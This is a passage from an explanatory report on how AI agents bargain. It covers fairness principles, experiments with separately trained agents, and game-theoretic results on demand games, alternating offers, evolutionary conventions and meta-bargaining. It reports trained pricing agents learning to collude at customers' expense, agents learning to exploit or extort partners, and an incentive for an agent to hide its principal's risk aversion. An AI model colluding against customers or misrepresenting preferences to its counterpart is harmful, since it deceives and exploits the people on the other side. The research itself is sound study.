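The pairing that scored 0.12 rises to 0.69 if the inequity-averse agent becomes flexible and to 0.91 if the utilitarian one does. Pairings that already scored well changed little when an agent became flexible, and sometimes scored lower. The pairing that scored 0.92, for example, drops to 0.85 if its inequity-averse agent becomes flexible. Stastny and colleagues argue that adding principles to an agent's set leaves both players at least as well off. The scores fit that claim only loosely, but they measure the joint outcome rather than each player's payoff, and some of the differences may be noise.

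In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents accepted no principle in common. With two principles, this can happen only when one agent accepts just the utilitarian principle and the other just the inequity-averse one.

Agents with larger sets of principles could take much longer to agree. Suppose each agent has ten principles that all recommend different actions, and picks one at random each round with equal probability. If the agents share all ten, they match in one round out of ten, after an average of nine failed rounds. If they share only one, they match on it in one round out of a hundred, after an average of 99 failed rounds. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent with many principles should favor those its partner is more likely to hold.

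### What flexibility costs

An agent that accepts several fairness principles will follow whichever of them a less flexible partner insists on. In the researchers' example, an agent that accepts two principles follows the inequity-averse one if its partner accepts nothing else.

In the concert game, this gives each principal a choice between sending a rigid agent, which insists on the concert its principal prefers, and a flexible one. Two flexible agents settle on each concert half the time. Leaving out the failed rounds at the start, the average payoffs per round are:

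| | Column sends a flexible agent | Column sends a rigid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Row sends a flexible agent | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Row sends a rigid agent | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each principal does best by sending a rigid agent against a flexible one and a flexible agent against a rigid one. So there are two equilibria, and the principals rank them differently. The bargaining problem has moved from the agents to the people who build them. Stastny and colleagues say that players who expect bargaining to fail have an incentive to include more than their preferred principle, but this is true only if they expect a rigid opponent. If they expect a flexible one, they have an incentive to include only their preferred principle.

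Partial flexibility has the same problem. Suppose Row's agent picks Bach 90% of the time when it draws, while Column's agent draws evenly. They still match half the time, so Row's bias causes no extra delay, but nine out of ten matches are now on Bach. If Column's agent responds by picking Stravinsky 90% of the time, they match in only 18% of rounds and fail about 4.6 times on average before they match.

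The appendix argues that no policy can remove the tradeoff entirely. Always meeting at Stravinsky is an equilibrium, so while Column's agent follows that plan, no other policy, including insisting on Bach, earns Row more than the 2 it gets by going along. By the same argument, Column earns at most 1 against an agent that follows the Bach plan. An agent can escape this limit only by being willing to go to either concert. But if Row's agent is willing to do that, it can't be half of a stable pair that always goes to Bach, because Column would do better by insisting on Stravinsky. This holds even if the agents can talk to each other first.

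The argument leaves open how much a flexible agent has to lose, and later proposals use acceptance rules to limit the loss.

### What the experiment assumed

Each agent knew its partner's payoffs. The tit-for-tat agents needed this information during play as well as in training, because they had to work out what the partner gained from each action. Real principals often have reasons to hide or misstate their preferences, so an agent that has to rely on its partner's account of those preferences could mistake greed for a different fairness principle.

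The researchers also wrote the set of principles and the switching procedure by hand. They suggest that future agents might deliberate about the principles, perhaps by debating the axioms behind them. They assumed that both agents had the same correct model of their environment, but two negotiators who agree on what is fair may still clash if one expects the joint project to earn twice as much as the other does.

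### Later tests of separately trained agents

More recent experiments have varied the training but not the fairness principle, which helps to separate the two effects. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of simple pricing agents, each pair acting as two competing sellers in a simulated market. On average the pairs learned to hold their prices about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then stopped the learning and matched agents from different runs. That fraction fell from 0.669 to 0.134, although all the agents had the same learning method and the same goal. (Customers would welcome this failure, since the sellers were cooperating at their expense.)

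These agents also punished helpful behavior. When the researchers forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period, its rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after being undercut. Agents that keep learning can partly recover from a change of partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe earlier work by Calvano and others in which re-matched sellers' profit gains fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly returned, but only after tens of thousands more periods.

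So training agents separately can be enough to break cooperation, which fits the mild losses that Stastny and colleagues found between agents with the same principle. But separate training doesn't always break cooperation. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tested DUOS, a method that learns its own rule for updating an agent's policy. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two DUOS agents from the same training run cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds, and agents from different runs did about as well.

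Lee and colleagues also held tournaments between agents trained by different methods, including one in the game of Chicken. Each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if both drive straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. All four of the standard fairness principles recommend that both swerve. But agents trained by two other methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, drove straight, and the DUOS agents didn't yield to them, so they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the M-FOS and SHAPER agents had learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against simple learners that don't try to influence their partners. The DUOS agents had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, and a version trained on Chicken scored higher. Training can produce agents that insist on an outcome without any principle behind it, so an impasse between two AI agents doesn't prove that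 they disagree about fairness.

The same experiments give more evidence that adaptable agents can be exploited. When DUOS played the prisoner's dilemma against a simple learner, the learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that trained against a varied pool of partners learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But when the researchers stopped training an agent that had learned to identify its partner and respond as well as possible, other agents learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, they became more cooperative, so being exploitable may matter less if both sides keep learning. Language models can be exploited too. In a shared river-cleaning game in *OpenSocialJax* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the cleaning while two other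 models almost stopped.

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, come closest to replacing the hand-written set of principles with a learned one. They train a population of agents in self-play, measure how well each agent does with every other, and group the ones that work well with the same partners, treating each group as a *convention*. They then train further agents that can each adapt to only some of the conventions, and a main agent that practises with all these partners. Because the partners differ in which conventions they can follow, the main agent learns to probe each new one. It steers a flexible partner toward the best convention they can both follow, and if a partner knows only one convention, it follows that one. When paired with partners that could follow several conventions, the main agent did better than earlier methods.

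Sriraman and colleagues tested steering a partner only in games where both players receive the same reward, so the partner loses nothing by being steered. In a bargaining problem, an agent could use the same skill to find out which partners will give way and then insist on the outcome it prefers.

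## Does game theory single out one agreement?

In the concert game, LOLA agents from separate training runs failed because the runs had settled on different stable agreements. They would have done better if game theory gave every capable agent a reason to expect the same agreement. Economists have looked for such a reason since the 1950s. Many of their arguments lead to the Nash principle, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, but small changes in the assumptions lead to other deals.

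### The Nash demand game

In the *Nash demand game*, two players each name the payoff they want without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands are feasible together, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) treats this game as the basic model of bargaining in which both sides can commit to a position.

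Every deal on the frontier is a Nash equilibrium of this game. When each player demands its own part of such a deal, a player that asks for more makes the demands incompatible and gets 0, and a player that asks for less gets less. So the deals picked by all four fairness principles are equilibria, even the utilitarian (12, 0).

There are also equilibria without a deal. Suppose player 1 demands 13 from the joint project and player 2 demands 7. Neither demand can be met, whatever the other player demands, so neither player can get anything by changing only its own. The earlier demands of 7.2 and 5.14, which were incompatible, are not an equilibrium, because either player would gain by lowering its demand enough to reach a deal.

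### Uncertainty about what is feasible

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived his solution both from axioms and from a model of negotiation. In the version he published in 1953, the players in the demand game are slightly unsure where the frontier lies, but they agree on the probability p that any given pair of demands is feasible. This probability is 1 well inside the frontier and falls smoothly to 0 as the demands approach it.

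Each player now has to weigh a larger payoff against a larger risk of getting nothing. The frontier of the joint project is the line 0.75·u1 + u2 = 9, so suppose p depends only on the total s = 0.75·u1 + u2. Player 1 maximizes u1·p(s) and player 2 maximizes u2·p(s). Setting each derivative to zero gives

p + 0.75·u1·p′ = 0 and p + u2·p′ = 0

where p′ is the slope of p. Both equations can hold only if 0.75·u1 = u2. As the uncertainty shrinks, s approaches 9, so both sides of that equation approach 4.5 and the demands approach (6, 4.5). This is the Nash outcome.

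The Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, (7.2, 3.6), fails this test. A 1% increase in player 1's demand raises s by 0.054, while a 1% increase in player 2's raises it by only 0.036. Player 2 can gain the same percentage at a smaller risk, so it still wants to raise its demand when player 1 does not.

The argument works only if both players hold the same p and p falls smoothly. Suppose instead they think the limit on s is equally likely to be anywhere between 8.9 and 9. Then p stays at 1 until s reaches 8.9 and then abruptly starts to fall. Almost every division with s = 8.9 is now an equilibrium, because the risk of asking for slightly more outweighs the gain. The equilibria without a deal remain under either kind of uncertainty, since demands of 13 and 7 are still impossible.

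### Noisy demands

Critics objected that Nash had tailored his uncertainty to the game. Carlsson (1991), in *A Bargaining Model Where Parties Make Errors*, used a more natural source of uncertainty. A buyer and a seller each name a price, and a small random error changes each price before the prices are compared. Carlsson claimed that an equilibrium of this game approaches the Nash solution as the errors shrink. But Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, found that Carlsson's formulas for the players' expected payoffs were wrong, which leaves the proof in doubt.

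Van Essen proved the result for a simpler model in which every error between −z and z is equally likely. If the buyer's reported price is at least the seller's, the buyer pays its own reported price and the seller receives its own, so any difference between them is lost. The model has exactly one equilibrium in which the two ever trade, and it approaches an even split of the surplus as z goes to 0. An even split is the Nash outcome here because both players value money in proportion to its amount.

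The machine from the start of the report is worth 60 to its seller and 100 to the buyer. With errors of up to 1, the equations give an asking price of 79.10 and a bid of 80.90. The gap of 1.80 protects the players against the errors, and the deal fails only about 0.5% of the time. If the seller asks for more or the buyer bids less, the deal is more likely to fail, which is why other prices near the frontier are no longer stable. But if the seller asks for at least 101 and the buyer bids at most 59, no error can make the bid reach the asking price, and neither player can profit by changing its price alone.

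Van Essen suggests that rounding rules and coding mistakes in online markets could create this kind of uncertainty. Noise could also come from principals who instruct their agents imperfectly. Burtraw (1993) modelled this case in *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* and numerically found a unique equilibrium, in which the agents sometimes fail to agree. In all these models, each player must know how the noise behaves for both sides.

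### Risk dominance

Suppose the players consider only the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal (7.2, 3.6), which player 1 prefers, and the egalitarian deal (5.14, 5.14), which player 2 prefers. Each player can insist on its preferred deal or concede by demanding only what it would get under the other.

| | Player 2 concedes | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists | 7.2, 3.6 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 concedes | 5.14, 3.6 | 5.14, 5.14 |

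Both deals are equilibria. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed comparing such equilibria by *risk dominance*. For each equilibrium, we multiply what each player would lose if they alone departed from it. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, player 1 would lose 2.06 and player 2 would lose 3.6, for a product of 7.41. Under the egalitarian deal, player 1 would lose 5.14 and player 2 would lose 1.54, for a product of 7.93. The egalitarian deal therefore risk-dominates the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal.

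The idea is that players who don't know what to expect will lean toward the equilibrium that takes less confidence to play. Player 1 should insist only if it thinks player 2 is more than 71.4% likely to concede, while the threshold for player 2 is 70%.

For two frontier deals x and y, where player 1 prefers x, the comparison is between (x1 − y1)·x2 and y1·(y2 − x2). When expanded, both expressions contain −y1·x2, which cancels and leaves x1·x2 to compare with y1·y2. The deal with the larger product of gains therefore always wins, so the Nash deal (6, 4.5), which has the largest product, beats every other deal one-on-one.

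Harsanyi reached the same conclusion from a rule that Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930. Each player divides what it would gain if the other conceded by what it would lose if they failed to agree, and the player with the smaller ratio concedes. Here the ratios are 0.40 for player 1 and 0.43 for player 2, so player 1 gives way. (Binmore and colleagues print the rule with the inequality reversed, but their conclusion that the larger product wins requires this version.)

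Harsanyi had to defend this rule with what the survey calls "semi-cooperative" principles of rationality, because a player's own interest doesn't require it to follow the rule. If player 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that player 2 will concede, it does better by insisting. Risk dominance also doesn't always give an answer. In the asymmetric concert game, the product is 4 at either concert, so neither risk-dominates the other.

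### Taking turns

In the demand game, a player can't revise its demand. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied players who take turns making offers. Player 1 proposes a division of a pie of size 1, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 refuses, it makes its own proposal one period later, and so on without limit. Suppose each period of delay multiplies the value of a deal by δ, a number between 0 and 1.

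Rubinstein looked for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's plan is still its best choice after anything that might have happened. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. Let x be the share that a proposer gets. A player that refuses an offer becomes the proposer one period later, which is worth δx to it now. So the current proposer offers δx and keeps 1 − δx. This means x = 1 − δx, and the first proposer's share is

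x = 1/(1 + δ)

At δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6% and the other player 47.4%. At δ = 0.99, the shares are 50.3% and 49.7%.

An argument by Shaked and Sutton shows that no other division is possible. Let M be the largest share a proposer gets in any such equilibrium and m the smallest. A responder accepts any offer above δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. It never accepts less than δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. Subtracting gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m), which is possible only if M and m are equal.

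The same method works for the joint project. Let (u1, u2) be the deal when player 1 proposes and (v1, v2) the deal when player 2 does. Each responder gets just enough to accept, so v1 = δ·u1 and u2 = δ·v2. At δ = 0.9, the two deals are (6.32, 4.26) and (5.68, 4.74). The two equations imply that u1·u2 = v1·v2, so both deals have the same product of gains. As δ approaches 1, the deals converge along the frontier, from opposite sides, to the point with the largest product, (6, 4.5).

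*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that this limit also holds when players don't mind waiting but fear that the talks will break down after a refusal. The disagreement point to use depends on why the players want to settle. It is what they get from talking forever if they are impatient, and what they get after a breakdown if they fear one.

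A player's option to take a deal elsewhere may not affect the agreement. Suppose two equally patient players divide a pie of size 1, and player 2 could walk away and get 0.3. In Rubinstein's game with very short delays between offers, player 2 still gets 0.5, because a threat to leave for 0.3 isn't believable. If an analyst treats 0.3 as player 2's disagreement payoff, the Nash formula gives it 0.65. Two agents that both follow the Nash principle could therefore fail to agree, with player 1 demanding 0.5 and player 2 demanding 0.65.

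### How fragile the answer is

Patience has a large effect on the split. If player 1 has a discount factor of 0.99 per period and player 2 has one of 0.98, player 1 gets 67% when it proposes first. The form of the delay cost matters even more. If each period of delay costs the players fixed amounts instead of a percentage, say 0.02 of the pie for the first proposer and 0.03 for the other player, Rubinstein's result gives the first proposer the whole pie. If those costs are swapped, the first proposer gets only 0.02. If both players have the same small fixed cost, there are many equilibria again, and in some of them the players refuse offers before they agree.

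The unique answer also requires finely divisible offers. Binmore and colleagues explain that if two players split a dollar in whole cents, and each period of delay reduces its value to them by less than 1%, any division can be an equilibrium. Suppose both expect a split of 70 to 30 and player 1 asks for 71 cents. Player 2 would rather refuse and get 30 cents a little later than take 29 now. They considered this case unusual, but it may be normal for software agents because they can exchange offers so quickly. At an annual interest rate of 10%, a one-second delay reduces a deal's value by about three billionths, while one cent is a millionth of a $10,000 deal.

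Game theory can also fail to single out one agreement when the parties keep dealing with each other while they negotiate, as companies often do. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* covers players who interact in another game until they reach a deal. If they are patient enough, there can again be many equilibria, some with delayed agreement, even though both players are fully rational and know all the payoffs.

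### Conventions that grow from experience

Players may also come to expect the same deal because they have seen others make it. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed how a population with limited knowledge can settle on one equilibrium. In another paper of the same year, he applied the method to the Nash demand game:

1. There are two populations, such as buyers and sellers. In each period, one member of each population meets the other and they play the demand game once.
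2. Each player looks at a random sample of demands that the other population made in recent periods.
3. It usually makes the demand that would have earned the most on average against that sample.
4. Occasionally it makes an error and demands something else at random.

Without errors, the populations eventually settle on a *convention*, in which everyone demands their part of the same deal. Errors can dislodge it. Suppose the convention in the joint project is (7.2, 3.6), demands move along the frontier in steps of 0.1 for player 1 and 0.075 for player 2, and everyone samples 1,000 past demands. A few members of population 2 mistakenly ask for 3.675. A member of population 1 who sees these demands can keep asking for 7.2 and sometimes get nothing, or ask for 7.1 and always get a deal. Asking for 7.1 gives up 0.1 of the 7.2 payoff, or 1.39%, so it becomes worthwhile once 14 of the 1,000 sampled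 demands are errors.

| Convention | Errors that make population 1 give way | Errors that make population 2 give way |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (7.2, 3.6) | 14 | 21 |
| Nash (6, 4.5) | 17 | 17 |
| Egalitarian (5.14, 5.14) | 20 | 15 |

The smaller number in each row determines how easily the convention breaks, and it is largest for the Nash deal. Larger errors can also break a convention, but more of them have to occur. As errors become rarer, 17 of them together become far less likely than 14 or 15, so in the long run the populations spend almost all their time near the Nash deal. Game theorists call such a convention *stochastically stable*.

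The players don't have to know anything about the Nash principle, and some of them can be more sophisticated than others. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) added players who anticipate how the other side will respond to recent demands. They sometimes gain from this, but the Nash deal is still the long-run outcome if everyone has equally good information about the past. Robles added impatience to Young's model and found that more patient players get more weight in the Nash formula.

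The long run may be very long, because the rarer the errors, the longer a population stays with whatever convention it reached first. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied farm contracts in Illinois. They describe customary terms as standard within a locality and self-perpetuating, because they shape local expectations of what is fair. Two agents that learned from different markets could therefore bring different conventions to a negotiation, much as agents from separate training runs do.

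### When other deals win

Young (1998), in *Conventional Contracts*, changed the demand game into a *contract game*, where players get nothing unless they name exactly the same deal, as in the concert game. Two players who both ask for too little therefore get nothing, whereas in the demand game they would get what they asked for. The abstract describes the long-run contracts as efficient and "egalitarian", but Young uses "egalitarian" to mean that the payoffs lie near the middle of the frontier. The contracts approximate the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal rather than the egalitarian solution.

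In a contract game, one side's mistakes can lead the other side to switch to a better deal as well as a worse one. Suppose the convention is (6, 4.5), but a fraction q of population 2 mistakenly names a deal that gives player 1 nearly 12. Player 1 does better by naming that deal too if 12q is more than 6(1 − q), which is true when q is above one third. At (7.2, 3.6), the threshold is 37.5% for both populations, and no other deal has a higher threshold for the population that switches more easily. A player's best possible payoff affects these thresholds because the other side might offer it by mistake.

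Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) kept the contract game but assumed that people depart from the convention only to ask for more. This excludes mistaken offers of a player's best deal, and the long-run outcome becomes the Nash deal. Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, then assumed that people make errors less often when they lose more by them, and found two further outcomes. The table applies their four formulas to the joint project.

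| | People err in any direction | People err only by asking for more |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are equally likely | Kalai-Smorodinsky (7.2, 3.6) | Nash (6, 4.5) |
| Costly errors are less likely | "Logit" solution (4.97, 5.27) | Egalitarian (5.14, 5.14) |

The logit solution was new, and nobody had proposed it as a fairness principle. In this example it gives player 1 even less than the egalitarian deal does, although player 1's best possible payoff is higher than player 2's.

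Hwang and Newton (2014), in *A classification of bargaining solutions by evolutionary origin*, give an example with three stable agreements, worth (7, 5), (6, 6) and (5, 7) to the two sides, and a fourth option, worth (0, 10), that is not stable. If each side has one player and players are less likely to make errors that lose them more, the long-run outcome is (6, 6), because leaving it requires an error that loses a player 6, while leaving either of the others requires one that loses a player 5. If each side has ten players and all errors are equally likely, the long-run outcome is (5, 7), because leaving it takes five errors and leaving either of the others takes four. If each side has ten players and larger losses make errors less likely, the long-run outcome is (7, 5).

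Which outcome is stable in the long run also depends on how players learn. Binmore, Samuelson and Young (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Bargaining Models*, compared two kinds of best-response learning and found different stability conditions for each.

Hwang and colleagues tested experimentally which errors people make. Participants played contract games without knowing their opponents' payoffs, so they couldn't apply a norm about dividing the surplus. They made errors less often when those errors would reduce their own payoffs more, and 83% of the departures from a best response fit the assumption that people err by asking for more. On this evidence, Hwang and colleagues consider the egalitarian deal the most likely long-run convention. But they observed errors only over a short period and didn't observe a convention forming, and trained AI agents may err differently.

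### What a designer can use

A company that runs a negotiation platform can determine the deal by choosing the bargaining procedure. If equally patient agents alternate offers with little delay, and offers are finely divisible, the result is close to the Nash deal. An auction devised by Hervé Moulin gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal instead. Each player names a probability, and the one who names the higher probability, p, proposes a deal. The other player can accept the proposal or make a counteroffer. If the proposer accepts the counteroffer, a referee carries it out with probability p and otherwise leaves both players with their disagreement payoffs.

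Suppose player 1 wins this auction in the joint project. Player 2 could reject its proposal and ask for 6, which is worth 6p on average. Player 1 therefore has to offer 6p and keeps 12 − 8p. If player 2 wins, it has to offer 12p to player 1. Player 1 is indifferent between winning and losing when 12 − 8p = 12p, which gives p = 0.6, and player 2 is indifferent at the same value. Both bid 0.6 and the outcome is (7.2, 3.6). Player 1's principal would therefore prefer Moulin's auction to alternating offers, and player 2's principal would prefer the reverse. A platform can impose one procedure, but two companies that have to agree on a procedure face another bargaining problem.

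Binmore and colleagues write that the theory "has only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be, so a principal who thinks equal gains are fair need not change its mind just because alternating offers lead to a different agreement.

Agents that meet once, without a platform, may have no common procedure, no shared uncertainty and no history with each other. The Nash deal might still be a focal point for them, because many arguments lead to it and a designer could expect other designers to know this. Guessing that the other agent will accept the Nash deal would be reasonable if the designer knew nothing else about that agent, but the theorems don't guarantee that the guess is correct. If player 2's agent turned out to be egalitarian, player 1's agent would get nothing by demanding its Nash share of 6.

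## Can agents bargain over the fairness principle itself?

Two agents that follow different fairness principles could negotiate over which principle to use. Economists call this *meta-bargaining*, and *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) was the first paper to model it. In van Damme's game, each player names a principle, and a fixed procedure turns the two principles into a deal. A player can demand only what some general principle would give it.

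### Cutting down the claims

The procedure works like this:

1. Each player names a principle. A player's *claim* is the payoff that its own principle gives it.
2. If the two principles pick the same deal, the players adopt that deal.
3. Otherwise, the procedure removes every deal that would give either player more than its claim.
4. It applies the same two principles to the deals that remain, which produces new claims, and repeats until the claims meet.

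Suppose that in the joint project player 1 names the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle and player 2 names the Nash principle. Player 1 claims 7.2, which would leave 3.6 for player 2, but player 2 claims 4.5. The first cut lowers the players' best possible gains from 12 and 6 to 7.2 and 4.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky principle gives both players the same fraction t of these gains, so 4.5t = 9 − 5.4t and t = 0.909. Player 1's new claim is therefore 6.55.

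| Round | Player 1's claim (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | What it leaves for player 2 | Player 2's claim (Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6.55 | 4.09 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.26 | 4.30 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6.13 | 4.40 | 4.5 |
| Limit | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If player 1 claims c in one round, it claims 9c/(4.5 + 0.75c) in the next. The two claims are equal only at c = 6, so the players end up at the Nash deal.

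Player 2's claim stays at 4.5 because the Nash principle satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. None of the cuts removes the Nash deal, (6, 4.5), so the Nash principle still selects it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky principle doesn't satisfy that axiom because it depends on each player's best possible gain, which the first cut lowers by 40% for player 1 and only 25% for player 2.

### The theorem

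The theorem covers principles that are Pareto-optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant, as defined earlier, and also *risk-sensitive*, meaning that a player never does worse when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. Suppose two players divide a pie, and player 1's payoff is its share. If player 2's payoff is also its share, both get half. If player 2's payoff is instead the square root of its share, player 2 is more averse to risk, and player 1 gets 67% under the Nash principle and 62% under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

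*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that, among principles that meet these conditions, only Nash's is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. If both players name it, neither can gain by naming another admissible principle. For every other admissible principle, there is some bargaining problem in which a player would gain by switching.

The first half follows from independence of irrelevant alternatives. If player 2 names the Nash principle, it starts by claiming n2, its share of the Nash deal (n1, n2). While player 1 claims more than n1, no cut removes that deal, so player 2 keeps claiming n2, which leaves at most n1 for player 1. If player 1 ever claims less than n1, the next cut limits it to that smaller amount. Either way, player 1 can't get more than n1, which it would get by naming the Nash principle too.

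For the second half, suppose both players name another admissible principle, f. In at least one problem, f picks a different deal from the Nash principle, so one player gets less than it would under Nash. Suppose player 2 is the one who gets less, and it switches to naming the Nash principle. It gains from the switch if player 1's claim under f then falls all the way to n1.

The joint project shows why it does. Suppose f first gives player 1 a claim of 7.2, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle does. If we measure payoffs as fractions of the new limits, 7.2 and 4.5, the frontier after the first cut runs from (0.83, 1) to (1, 0.8). A set whose frontier runs straight from (0.8, 1) to (1, 0.8) is symmetric, so f must pick (0.9, 0.9) from it. We can turn this symmetric set into the real one by stretching the first 0.8 of player 1's payoff scale to 0.83 and squeezing the rest into the remaining 0.17.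 Additional payoff then counts for less near the top of the scale than near the bottom, which makes player 1 more risk-averse. By risk sensitivity, player 2 can't do worse in the real set than in the symmetric one, so f has to leave player 2 at least 90% of 4.5, or 4.05.

This is halfway between the 3.6 that player 1's first claim left for player 2 and the 4.5 that player 2 claims. The same comparison holds in each later round, so the gap at least halves every time and player 1's claim approaches 6. The comparison requires 0.83 to be at least 0.8, which is equivalent to 6 × 4.5 being at least 7.2 × 3.6. The Nash deal has the largest product of gains on any frontier, so the argument also applies to other bargaining problems.

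The theorem doesn't require players to believe in the principles they name. They name whichever principle gets them the most, so the result shows which principle is advantageous to name, not which is fair. A player that sincerely holds the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle gets 6 against a Nash opponent whether it names its own principle or Nash's.

### The principles it leaves out

Of the four principles that Stastny and colleagues list, the theorem allows only Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. It excludes the utilitarian and egalitarian principles because they are not scale-invariant. This restriction matters because, if the egalitarian principle were allowed, an egalitarian player's claim would also survive the cuts.

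Suppose player 2 names the egalitarian principle and claims 5.14, while player 1 again names Kalai-Smorodinsky. Player 1's claim falls from 7.2 to 6.15, then to 5.67, and tends to 5.14. Player 2 gets 5.14, compared with 4.5 if it had named the Nash principle. The version of the egalitarian principle that requires strictly equal gains also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so its solution stays at (5.14, 5.14) as long as that deal is available.

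If player 1 names the Nash principle instead, the procedure gets stuck. Player 1 claims 6 and player 2 claims 5.14. Removing every deal that gives either player more than they claim leaves both the Nash deal and the egalitarian deal in the set, so neither claim changes in any later round. The players are then in the same position as players who make incompatible demands in the Nash demand game.

So the theorem doesn't settle disputes with anyone who thinks the players' gains can be compared. The condition of risk sensitivity can also be challenged. In the pie example, the Nash principle gives player 2 a third of the pie instead of half only because player 2 is cautious, and someone could reasonably call that unfair. The principle also gives player 2's agent a reason to hide this caution. If the agent can convince the other side that player 2's payoff is simply its share of the pie, player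 2 gets half.

### Other procedures, other winners

Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's procedure can produce an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal. This happens in the joint project if each player names the principle that favors the other. Player 1 names Nash and claims 6, and player 2 names Kalai-Smorodinsky and claims 3.6. After the first cut, (6, 3.6) is the best remaining deal for both players, so both principles select it. But (7.2, 3.6) would be better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. Naeve-Steinweg proposed a modified procedure that avoids this defect and leads to the same conclusions about the Nash principle.

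Other modifications change which principle wins. In 1988, Chun published a version in *Economics Letters* under which only the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle is optimal in van Damme's sense. Chun's procedure could waste part of the gains, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) fixes this without changing the winner. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's procedure differently, so that naming the egalitarian principle is the only choice that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

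The game in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) lets any number of players name any bargaining solution, and it still supports the Nash solution. This answers the complaint that van Damme excluded the egalitarian principle in advance. But Trockel had to use a different game to get the result, and an egalitarian player would still need a reason to play it.

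Some procedures compromise between the named principles. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, improve the disagreement point at each stage until it reaches the frontier. Suppose, for example, that each stage guarantees each player the smaller of the two amounts the named principles would give them. If the players name Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash, player 1 is guaranteed 6 and player 2 is guaranteed 3.6. The frontier above that point is a straight line from (6, 4.5) to (7.2, 3.6), and both principles pick its midpoint, (6.6, 4.05). The result therefore depends on which principles the players name. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, propose a procedure called Unanimous-Concession. In one of their examples, it leads to the Nash deal when the agents hold "dual egalitarian criteria", so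 two agents can reach that deal even if neither starts from the Nash principle.

Compromise procedures can reward agents for naming extreme principles. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *The Averaging Mechanism*, studied a step-by-step procedure in which each agent does best to name its *dictatorial solution*, whatever the other agent names. This rule gives the agent as much as possible and the other only its disagreement payoff, and nobody would defend it as fair. When both agents name their dictatorial solutions, the result is a fifth principle, the discrete Raiffa solution. In the joint project, the two dictatorial solutions are (12, 0) and (0, 6), which average to (6, 3). With (6, 3) as the new disagreement point, they become (8, 3) and (6, 4.5), which average to (7, 3.75). That deal is on the frontier, so the procedure stops. Player 1 gets slightly less than under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

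| Procedure | Principle it leads to | Deal in the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| van Damme's, Naeve-Steinweg's repair of it, and Trockel's | Nash | (6, 4.5) |
| Chun's, and the repaired version | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (7.2, 3.6) |
| Further modification of Chun's | Egalitarian | (5.14, 5.14) |
| Averaging | Discrete Raiffa | (7, 3.75) |

### Who chooses the procedure?

Two agents that can't agree on a principle have the same reasons to disagree about the procedure. Player 1 would rather use Chun's procedure than van Damme's, because it leads to 7.2 instead of 6. Player 2 would rather use the version that leads to the egalitarian deal. If they can't settle on one, they get nothing. They could use another procedure to bargain over this one, but they would have to agree on that one too, and so on without end.

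An agent could escape this regress if some procedure were neutral between the principles, but van Damme's is not. It removes the deals that would give a player more than it claimed and then starts afresh, which assumes that the removed deals no longer matter to what is fair. That assumption is close to the axiom that Nash's defenders accept and Kalai and Smorodinsky's defenders reject. Player 1 could object that the project could still pay it up to 12, and that the procedure's cap of 7.2 doesn't change how much it is conceding. The theorem should therefore do little to persuade an agent that didn't already find the axiom plausible.

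The regress can stop if, as Torges suggested, the principals choose before they know their roles. Suppose two companies expect many projects like this one and expect to be player 1 in half of them. A procedure that leads to the Nash deal gives each company an average of 5.25 per project, and one that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal gives each 5.4. Both companies therefore prefer the second procedure.

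### Norms about norms

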